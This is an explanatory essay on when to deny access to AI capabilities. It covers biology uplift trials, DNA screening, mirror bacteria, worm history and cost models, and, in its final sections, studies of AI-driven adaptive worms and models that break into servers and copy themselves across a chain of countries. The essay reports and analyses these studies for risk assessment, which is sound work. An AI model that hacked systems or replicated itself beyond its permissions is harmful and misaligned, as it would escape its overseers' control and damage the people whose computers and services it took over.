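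Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial.

The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances, or that it greatly reduced them. The AI group still got further on nearly every step the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

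Some people thought this confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out which explanation was right.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at one task on which the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, but many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the AI. Poor hands-on skill may therefore explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41 percent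 (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent. They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes.

That makes the trial's result less reassuring about current models, though nobody has yet repeated the trial with them. Better advice would remove one obstacle, but most of the people who used the right materials and method still failed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that society shouldn't rely on attackers being inexperienced in the laboratory. They are right about that even if inexperience stops most people, because some attackers will have experience.

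Trials with novices may miss the people who matter most. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Organized groups can also pool their skills. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of risky biology research with its Claude models. Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists.

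Developers have become more worried about their own models. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but it did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model the same way. This judgment covers chemical weapons as well as biological ones, so we can't tell from it how much either model would help with a contagious pathogen.

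The company sells the public a version of Mythos 5.1 with strict biological safeguards, and offers a less restricted version only to people and organizations it has vetted. This is a fairly targeted form of access denial, because researchers who need the less restricted version can apply for it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, instead describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to see which gave a novice more help with planning. The trial involved no laboratory work, covered one pathogen and had no statistically significant result. This comparison is reasonable for judging what one more release would change. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each release can look harmless while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

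### Screening DNA orders

Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer orders and who they are, which is a way to prevent misuse without restricting AI models. This screening has had gaps, and companies and governments need to keep updating it.

Many large DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework that would have required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, but they missed the deadline. In July 2025 the government's AI Action Plan again called for screening. In September 2026 Gounder still found gaps in American rules on DNA screening and risky research, and found no legal guardrails against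 dangerous uses of AI in biology. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would impose biosecurity duties on sellers.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes regulation of these risks as under way but incomplete. Screening has made oddly little progress for a measure that both camps support. Until governments require it, restrictions on models have to prevent some of the harm that screening could prevent more effectively.

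### Mirror bacteria

The scientists who know the most about mirror bacteria have concluded that no response to them would be good enough. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control mirror bacteria either. The bacteria could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought drugs might protect some people, but they saw no way to protect whole ecosystems.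 They thought making such an organism would take at least a decade, and urged that nobody do it unless strong evidence showed it to be safe.

A mirror bacterium could multiply and spread in the environment without a host, so it could keep returning however well doctors isolated patients. If the scientists are right, hardening and response could at best save part of the living world, so prevention would be the only acceptable policy.

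The scientists' argument against making mirror bacteria resembles the one Taleb and colleagues made against genetically modified crops, in that both call for precaution before anyone has seen harm. But it is a better argument, because the scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages on how the harm would come about, while Taleb and colleagues dismissed requests for biological evidence. Abstaining also gives up little, since no one depends on mirror bacteria the way farmers already depended on modified crops. Chan and colleagues note that individual mirror molecules are promising as drugs, and scientists can keep studying many of them without making a living cell.

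The warning was addressed to scientists and their funders, and its recommendations do not include restrictions on AI. As long as making a mirror bacterium takes an expert team many years, governments can prevent it by monitoring a few laboratories. If AI made the work much easier, access to that capability would also matter. Delaying access by two or three years would help little, because no vaccine or air filter would be ready by then.

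### If prevention leaks

The best counterargument is that attackers will eventually get around any barrier, so responding quickly should take priority. Feldman and Feldman (2025) make this argument about models that design proteins in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*. Open versions of these models already circulate, and existing filters can't reliably tell a dangerous protein from a useful one, because scientists often have to test it in a laboratory to find out. The models also help discover drugs, so shutting them down would weaken the defense.

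Chan and colleagues provide some support for the claim that these tools have already spread, citing a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Among the tools that the survey team studied in detail and considered potentially dangerous, more than 60 percent were fully open-source.

Feldman and Feldman want the United States to be able to design a treatment in days, manufacture it in weeks and distribute it before an outbreak becomes a crisis. This would take better data on which treatments work, factories on standby, faster emergency approval and regular full-scale exercises. They say the country has no standing capacity to quickly make large amounts of computer-designed treatments.

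The article's practical proposals are good, and the evidence supports its conclusion that prevention can't be the only strategy. But its own points are reasons to doubt its other conclusion, that resilience is "the only viable defense". It says that an attacker needs to succeed only once, that designing a treatment is harder than designing a threat, and that defense is currently behind, so a country in that position should also want fewer attacks. It also acknowledges that a weapon requires DNA, a laboratory and a means of delivery, so prevention can still work at those points after a model has leaked.

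Faster vaccine design would also save little time. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing, manufacturing and approval took most of the rest of the year. AI could shorten some of those steps, but even if they took only 60 days, an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow from one case to about a million in that time.

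The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report led by former White House homeland security adviser Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, proposes a US strategy centered on resilience. The idea is that people have less reason to attack a country that can withstand the attack, so resilience would prevent some attacks and limit the damage from the rest.

This is plausible for a government or a terrorist group that wants something from its victims. A state that expected its biological weapon to fail, and expected to be blamed for using it, would probably not bother. It is less plausible for the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Some of them might give up if success looked impossible, but others could still try if they saw a small chance of success.

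Deterrence is also hard in biology for practical reasons. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, point out that attackers can hide a weapons program inside legitimate science and that it may be hard to tell who was responsible for an attack. They consider deterrence by denial insufficient by itself. "Denial" here means convincing attackers that they will fail, not denying them access to AI.

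Respirators and ventilation work without anyone knowing what is in the air, whereas scientists have to match a vaccine to a particular germ. According to another article from the Belfer Center, a new kind of biological attack would be "nearly impossible to prepare for", which may be true of vaccines but is much less true of respirators and ventilation. The fastest response is whatever people installed or stockpiled before the attack, so if speed is the priority, governments should probably pay for that before they pay for faster drug design.

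A country can use both prevention and resilience as separate layers of defense, like those in Lohn's model. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise concludes that no single intervention is enough, and calls current American measures ill-equipped to prevent these attacks.

Denying access to the AI capabilities most dangerous for contagious pathogens is therefore reasonable while so little of the hardening exists, even though the trials leave it unclear how much AI helps in the laboratory. The case for denial would be weaker if clean air and good respirators became common enough to push R below 1 for most diseases, and stronger if a new trial with current models found that many more novices could finish the laboratory work.

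## Computer worms and what they have cost

Computer worms can spread much faster than any germ, yet no worm has done nearly as much damage as a pandemic. Worms are therefore a good test of whether spread alone makes a harm catastrophic.

### How a worm spreads and what it does

A worm has two parts. One copies it to new computers, and the other, the payload, acts on each computer it reaches. The payload may destroy files, send spam or do nothing, so a worm's spread indicates little about its severity, just as a germ's R indicates little about how many patients die.

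In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 17 major worm attacks listed by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. They counted only four worms that were built to damage data on many computers. Most of the others did harm by clogging networks with traffic or by using infected computers to send spam and attack websites. The table shows five of the 17.

| Worm | Computers infected | What it did to them | What limited the harm |
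|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | About 50 million | Corrupted documents | Users had to open an attachment |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | No lasting damage, but heavy network traffic | Few computers were vulnerable |
| Conficker (2008) | About 10 million | Put them under criminals' control | The criminals never used it for a major attack |
| WannaCry (2017) | About 230,000 in the first hours | Encrypted files | A researcher found an off switch |
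| NotPetya (2017) | About 670,000 | Made files unrecoverable | Its makers aimed it at Ukraine |

Conficker infected about 15 times as many computers as NotPetya but did far less harm. Conficker's makers, a Ukrainian criminal group, had drawn so much attention that they were afraid to use the network of infected computers they had built.

Slammer was the fastest. It infected 90 percent of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes, which left no time for anyone to respond. Computers escaped infection only if they didn't run the vulnerable software or already had the patch, which had been available for six months. Even their owners could suffer, because the worm's traffic clogged networks. But Slammer carried no payload, so it did no direct damage to the computers it infected.

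Slammer therefore had two of the three properties that make a spreading harm catastrophic, because its R was above 1 and it grew faster than anyone could respond. It lacked the third property, which is severe and irreversible harm.

### Why the early worms stopped

Thirteen of the 17 attacks happened between 1999 and 2004. Individual hackers were probably behind many of them, and some seem to have wanted to show off. The work was also easy by later standards. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that ILOVEYOU took one person two weeks.

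Companies responded by hardening computers. Most early worms traveled by email. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that was blocking more than 90 percent of unwanted mail a year later. It also began releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly because of the worms. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent. Only two attacks on the list happened between 2005 and 2016.

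Hardening may not be the whole explanation, because worms are also a poor way to make money. WannaCry's victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, while North Korea, which apparently launched it, stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. A worm that spreads widely also attracts police in many countries. Profit-seeking criminals had good reason to give up on worms even if they could still make them.

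But people who want attention or destruction don't care about profit, and their worms disappeared too. The reason may be that ordinary hackers can't make the most powerful exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for these, and Halstead and Righetti reason that if ordinary hackers could make them, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

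This history supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that hardening worked without restricting access to computers. But hardening took years, and worms infected millions of computers in the meantime.

### The two worms of 2017

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's analysts had reportedly spent almost a year developing one of them, EternalBlue, and had used it secretly for at least five years. Within about ten weeks of the release, other people had used it in two worms.

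WannaCry appeared on May 12. The number of infected computers doubled about every 1.2 hours, so it could grow a thousandfold in 12 hours. Covid took about a month to grow that much. After seven hours, a security researcher registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. Registering it turned out to trigger an off switch, and the worm mostly stopped encrypting files on new computers.

NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian hackers had broken into the company that made an accounting program used by 80 percent of Ukrainian firms, and they sent the worm out through that program. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying was pointless because nobody could decrypt the files. According to one Ukrainian official, it disabled about 10 percent of the country's computers, half of them permanently. It also reached foreign companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company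 Maersk, and hit many firms in Russia.

NotPetya was probably the most expensive cyberattack ever, even though it spread only within organizations' networks and not across the open internet. Most of its reach came from the popularity of one accounting program that the attackers had compromised. An attacker who gets into a widely used product can therefore do enormous damage with fairly limited spread, while a more contagious worm that carries no destructive code can do much less.

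Microsoft had released a patch for the flaws in March, two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. Many owners hadn't installed it. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach computers that had the patch, so one unpatched computer could endanger the rest of an office.

The leak is also evidence about who can build such a worm. Anybody could download the tools, and there are far more individual hackers than government teams, but both destructive worms came from states. Somebody else released EternalRocks, which used seven of the stolen tools, compared with two in WannaCry. It had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down within weeks after journalists noticed it.

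### Estimating the cost

Most published damage estimates for the early worms are nearly worthless. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the largest figures came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its methods secret and could gain customers by publishing alarming numbers. Its data implied that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organizations found that cybercrime losses grew 1.6-fold.

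The evidence for NotPetya is better. Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found eight large companies outside Ukraine that had reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no such supplier, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, bringing the total to $9.1 billion.

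The true cost could be lower, because some of the lost sales went to competitors or happened a few months later. It could also be higher, because the study leaves out governments and Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had three-quarters of the infections. A cruder estimate, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost 0.5 percent of the country's GDP, is only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

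Customers bore about 80 percent of the $9.1 billion. They lost money because a supplier had stopped working, and they didn't pass the worm on. A bounded attack that shut down the same eight companies for as long would have hurt those customers just as much, so self-propagation accounts for less than the full $9.1 billion.

*Self-Propagating and Bounded Harms: When to Deny Access to AI Capabilities and When to Rely on Mitigation* estimates that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion. The lower figure is extrapolated from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million. The authors have little confidence in it, since it depends on several guesses. The upper figure is based on the assumption that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection.

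### What the worst case would have cost

Both worms could have been much worse. WannaCry had an off switch, NotPetya's makers targeted one country, and a patch was available before either attack. Halstead and Righetti compare four ways of estimating what worst-case versions would have cost in 2017.

| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes that nobody disconnects or patches anything |
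| Apply Ukraine's claimed loss of 0.5% of GDP to the world | $408 billion | Nobody can verify the claim |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Use scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | Some of the calculations are unpublished |

The third figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. The assumed 100 million destroyed computers at $500 each would come to $50 billion, but the correction hardly affects the conclusion.

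The trillion-dollar figure is too high partly because a worm, like an epidemic, doesn't keep spreading at its early rate. It slows down as it runs out of computers to infect, and owners have time to unplug the rest. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close, and losing the others adds less. An estimate that allows for both effects puts the cost of a worst-case version on the order of $100 billion.

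That is a huge sum, but it is only about 0.1 percent of world economic output in 2017. Even the $3.9 trillion estimate would be about 5 percent of one year's output, far less than the lasting fall of more than half that Bostrom counts as devastation.

Windows 10 already resisted both worms in 2017, and security software has since become better at detecting when a computer suddenly starts contacting many others. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today. Their lower limit is $10 billion in one part of the study and $1 billion in another.

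### Who is able and who is willing

Their risk model covers worms that damage data. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, it multiplies the chance that attackers can build such a worm by the chance that they would want to release it and by the damage it would do. The chance of at least one attack can then be calculated as for many independent attackers, except that each class has its own probability.

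The model divides the work of building a worm into developing an "elite exploit" and doing everything else. An elite exploit gives an attacker a high degree of control over software on more than 10 million computers, without users having to click on anything. The table gives the study's median estimates for one year.

| Attackers | Estimated number | At least one is willing | Able to develop the exploit | Able to do the rest |
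|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 99% | About 0% | 1% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Experienced teams of about ten | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| States such as North Korea | 10 to 50 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 95% | 100% |

Most people who would release a destructive worm can't build one, and those with the ability usually don't want to. States have better uses for a rare exploit, such as spying, and a worm might hit their own companies, as NotPetya hit Russia's. Multiplying the medians gives about a 4 percent chance each year that someone launches such an attack, with states accounting for nearly all of that probability.

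Halstead and Righetti then ask what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assume that the model has no safeguards and that anyone can download it.

The answer depends heavily on whether AI also helps with the rest of the work, the second bottleneck. If only the professionals' 0.1 percent in the table rises to 25 percent, the yearly chance of an attack goes from about 4 to about 6 percent. If AI also makes the rest of the work easy for them, the yearly chance rises to about 25 percent. These figures are simple calculations from the medians, while the study runs simulations over a range of values. Halstead and Righetti think a model that could write elite exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too.

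The model also treats everyone in a class as equally able, which fits badly with a scenario in which only a quarter of the class gains an ability. The paper says a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who have done very well in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in summer 2025, had 21 respondents, including eight experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including only four experts.

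The median expert thought that AI help of this kind would raise the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 from about 12 to 41 percent. For the median superforecaster, it would go from about 5 to 15 percent. The respondents' estimates of the total expected damage for the year also rose:

- **Experts:** from about $15 billion to $67 billion
- **Superforecasters:** from about $10 billion to $33 billion

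Halstead and Righetti find even the starting figures implausible, because worms have caused an average of only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. They put more weight on their risk model, in which AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack.

Part of the gap may come from very unlikely but extreme losses. Both groups estimated about a one in 1,000 chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A one in 1,000 chance of losing $5 trillion adds $5 billion to the expected total, so a small disagreement about a very unlikely disaster can affect that total more than everything known about ordinary worms.

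Estimates also differed on basic matters. The study gives a 4 percent chance that at least one experienced hacking team would be willing to launch a destructive worm, while the median expert said 60 percent and the median superforecaster 90 percent. The experts were chosen because they were easy to recruit, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Nobody will be able to check most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical test result. There were so few respondents that one or two different answers could change a median a lot, and Halstead and Righetti ask readers to trust only the order of magnitude.

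The results are also out of date. The survey took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, when AI models were good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. An earlier Claude model had produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced them 181 times.

The median expert had expected AI to reach the study's threshold in the early 2030s, but Halstead and Righetti now think that forecast is too late. When they finished writing in 2026, they didn't think any model had met the threshold, partly because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they couldn't rule out that an open-weight version would meet it. If Uren is right that open-weight models have caught up in cybersecurity, the scenario may already be close to reality.

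### The months after a new model

AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so the study's estimates could be too high if defenders use it first. The study measures the offense-defense balance by comparing what defenders spend with the least an attacker must spend to have a given chance of success. AI can speed up the writing of both exploits and patches, but it does less to get people to install the patches.

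Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used software today, 90 percent of installations may happen within two weeks to three months. They therefore expect the danger to rise for that long after the release of a more capable model.

Defenders should start to benefit more after about six to 12 months, as companies replace old software with versions they have checked with AI before release. The longer-term effect is unclear. It depends partly on how many flaws remain and whether attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones, because defenders can fix the flaws that both sides find.

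A technology can favor attackers and still lead to fewer attacks. Suppose AI makes worms easier to build for a few powerful states that have no wish to release them, and also helps companies fix flaws. Attacking becomes easier relative to defending, but the number of worms falls. The number of attacks therefore depends heavily on which attackers get the capability, as well as on the balance between attack and defense.

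A danger that peaks in the first few months is a better argument for a temporary delay, which Toner also supports, than for permanent denial. The median respondents thought giving defenders a head start would reduce the risk, whereas keeping a model from them for years would leave more flaws unfixed.

### Why computers recover

Worms spread like epidemics, but the damage is easier to repair because owners can restore their computers from backups or replace them for a few hundred dollars each.

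Defenders can also stop the spread in ways that have no equivalent in medicine. A company can unplug its whole network in an afternoon, while a city can't keep everyone apart for long without great hardship. Programmers can copy a finished patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through factories and clinics. A patch also stops any worm that depends on the flaw it closes.

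A worm also can't infect computers that don't run the software it attacks. About 400 million computers, roughly a fifth of the world's total, ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could have infected. Variety in software limits how many computers a worm can reach even before anyone responds, much as immunity in part of a population limits the spread of a disease.

These advantages are weaker against a worm that can change its methods as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti leave such worms out of their model, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI makes them possible.

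### What could make a worm irreversible

The most obvious danger is to people who depend on the computers. NotPetya infected every Windows computer in one American hospital network and nearly all of those in a group of Ukrainian hospitals. Even if a hospital restores its records a week later, patients may already have died because treatment came too late. Halstead and Righetti's $100 billion figure includes only economic damage, not harm to health.

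Hospitals are not the only services that depend on networked computers. In Scientific American, researchers who built an experimental AI-powered worm name drinking water, energy, food and communications as others. Losing one of these four for a few hours is an inconvenience, but losing several for weeks could kill people whose own computers were never infected.

Physical damage is harder to cause. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to break Iranian nuclear centrifuges, in an operation that reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including spying and tests on copies of the equipment. Halstead and Righetti think attacks on electrical grids and similar machinery are still very difficult. But a power company that lost its office computers might have to shut down even if its generators were undamaged.

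A worm could also destroy the backups its victims need to recover. NotPetya nearly wiped out all of Maersk's data, and one backup server in Ghana survived only because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. A company that keeps all its backups connected to its main network may lose them in the same attack.

In one Lloyd's scenario, a worm that deletes backups costs $193 billion, compared with $159 billion for a similar worm that doesn't. But the worm that deletes backups also infects about 22 percent more companies, which accounts for the whole difference. Losing backups therefore adds almost nothing to the cost per company in this scenario, which is hard to believe. Recovery would be even slower if the worm also disabled the power and communications that technicians need to rebuild everything else.

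Ordinary preparation provides most of the protection against such a worm. Companies can keep some backups offline, and hospitals can practice working on paper. Where they haven't, there is a stronger case for temporarily withholding an AI model that would let thousands of people build a destructive worm.

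## Worms that use AI and AI systems that copy themselves

Past worms could exploit only the weaknesses their authors had programmed them to use, so patches and the variety of software on different computers helped to contain them. Both protections would work less well against a worm that used an AI model to look for new weaknesses as it spread.

Suppose that each of ten common weaknesses exists on 5 percent of computers, independently of the others. A worm that can exploit only one of them can infect 5 percent of computers, and patching that weakness on all of those computers stops it. A worm that can exploit all ten can infect about 40 percent of computers. If everyone patches the same one of the ten weaknesses, the worm can still infect about 37 percent.

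### An experimental worm that adapts

Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, Cambridge and other institutions, built such a worm and published their results in June 2026. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual computers, including servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single powerful GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Nobody guided it after its release, and it devised a separate approach for each computer.

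The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for a week each time. In an average run, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 computers, took control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The copies made further copies, for five generations on average and seven at most. The paper also says that the worm took over 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure seems to be the share of the 31.3 computers on which the worm had identified the weakness.

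The worm's attempts to take control of a computer succeeded 44 percent of the time. In about two-thirds of the failures, the worm had found the right weakness but written faulty code. Other copies then tried again. If attempts were independent and each had a 44 percent chance of success, a computer would resist five in a row about 6 percent of the time. Extra attempts also cost the attacker no money, because the worm is designed to run on its victims' hardware.

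The researchers set up three computers with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read the public notices about these flaws and took control in 41 of 67 attempts. An adaptive worm could therefore start using a new flaw before most owners install the patch.

It relied on known flaws, badly configured software and reused passwords, so it also didn't need the rare, expensive exploits that Halstead and Righetti consider the main obstacle for ordinary hackers. Someone would still have to write the software that guides the model, which Guan and colleagues think mattered more than the model itself. They have withheld that software and the model's name.

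But the worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half of a small network, while Slammer spread around the world within minutes. The number of infected computers also rose roughly linearly at first, whereas standard epidemic formulas predict repeated doubling. The network may have been too small to show whether growth would speed up on a larger one.

The test network was easy to attack. Every computer had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could connect to all the others. Guan and colleagues call this layout a worst case and say that even basic separation between parts of the network would substantially limit the worm's reach.

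The copies in the main experiment also used a shared pool of GPUs and didn't have to set up their own AI model. The researchers tested that step separately, and it worked in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the result as "a persistent, self-sufficient virus" in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. "Self-sufficient" is mostly fair, given the separate test. Nobody knows how persistent the worm would be, because no defenders tried to remove it. A criminal's version could be harder to remove, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no way to hide and a newer model would probably write better code.

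### Copying a model to another computer

Other researchers have tested whether an AI system can install a working copy of a model somewhere else. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. In a later Fudan test, a fairly small open-weight model succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. The model already had access to the target, so the test measured copying, not breaking in.

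RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), separately measures whether a model can obtain computing power, get hold of a model's weights (its trained parameters), install copies and keep them running. The seven models AISI tested were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and maintain access. AISI warned that a model could pass every part separately and still fail to copy itself from start to finish.

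In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They told each model to break into a server and install a working AI model on it. The table leaves out attempts that the model refused.

| Model | Release | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
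| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Not given | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Not given | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the smaller one needs only a single GPU.

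In another test, the smaller Qwen model received one instruction on a computer in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the result was less dramatic than it sounds. The models copied themselves because the researchers told them to, and the servers were intentionally vulnerable. The first point is reassuring about AI systems acting on their own, but not about criminals, who would give the same instruction. The second is reassuring about both, because each server had one easy weakness and no further defenses, and stored its own login details where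 an intruder could find them.

### What a copy needs in order to spread

A chain of three copies doesn't show that an AI system would keep spreading, because that requires an R above 1. If *m* is the number of suitable computers a copy attacks before someone shuts it down, and *s* is its chance of success against each, then:

R = *m* × *s*

The smaller Qwen model succeeded 33 percent of the time, so each copy would have to attack more than three suitable computers to produce more than one new copy on average. In the test, the researchers directed each copy to exactly one computer.

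Time would probably not be the main obstacle. Air and colleagues report that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days. If one target in 50 were suitable, R would be about 1.6 and the copies would multiply. If one in 1,000 were suitable, R would be about 0.08 and they would soon die out.

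These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real share. A suitable server has to be reachable and vulnerable, and it needs a powerful enough GPU, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck.

The worm built by Guan and colleagues partly avoids this problem. It can infect computers that have no GPU, and copies on those computers send prompts to a model on an infected computer that has one. Only five of the 33 computers in the experiment hosted a model. If one of the five stopped working, copies could switch to another.

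But defenders can also exploit this design. If a company disconnected every computer with a suitable GPU, the remaining copies could not plan new attacks unless they could reach a model elsewhere. Securing those few computers first could help far more than securing computers at random, much as protecting the best-connected computers did in the simulations by Chernikova and colleagues.

### Small models on household devices

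That defense would fail if a capable model could run on almost any device. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes.

They tested several parts of the process:

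- **Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware.** A model with 9 billion parameters managed this on 8 of 9 types of hardware.
- **Running on cheap devices.** The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one.
- **Spreading through a network.** In a simulated network of eight Android devices, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't complete the sequence.

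At 0.39 tokens per second, a model takes about 13 minutes to write a 300-token paragraph, and taking over a single computer can require hundreds of exchanges with the model. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a program to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, the program would spread about as fast as Covid did in Europe before restrictions, and about 60 times more slowly than WannaCry.

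Slow growth would help defenders only if they could use the time. Nobody could shut the program down from one place, and the owner of an off-brand TV box may never receive a patch or notice that anything is wrong.

The program might also improve as it spread. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

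The warning drew strong criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, said that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed. He noted that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, the researchers had told the programs to spread, and the target devices required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. The business professor Ethan Mollick took the warning as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

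Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not show a model spreading across household devices by itself. GLM-5.2 is too large for such devices, so it ran on a separate server while it directed the copying. The lack of a login is also a serious limitation, because breaking in is a large part of what a worm has to do. His complaint that the researchers told the programs to spread is weaker, since a criminal would do that too.

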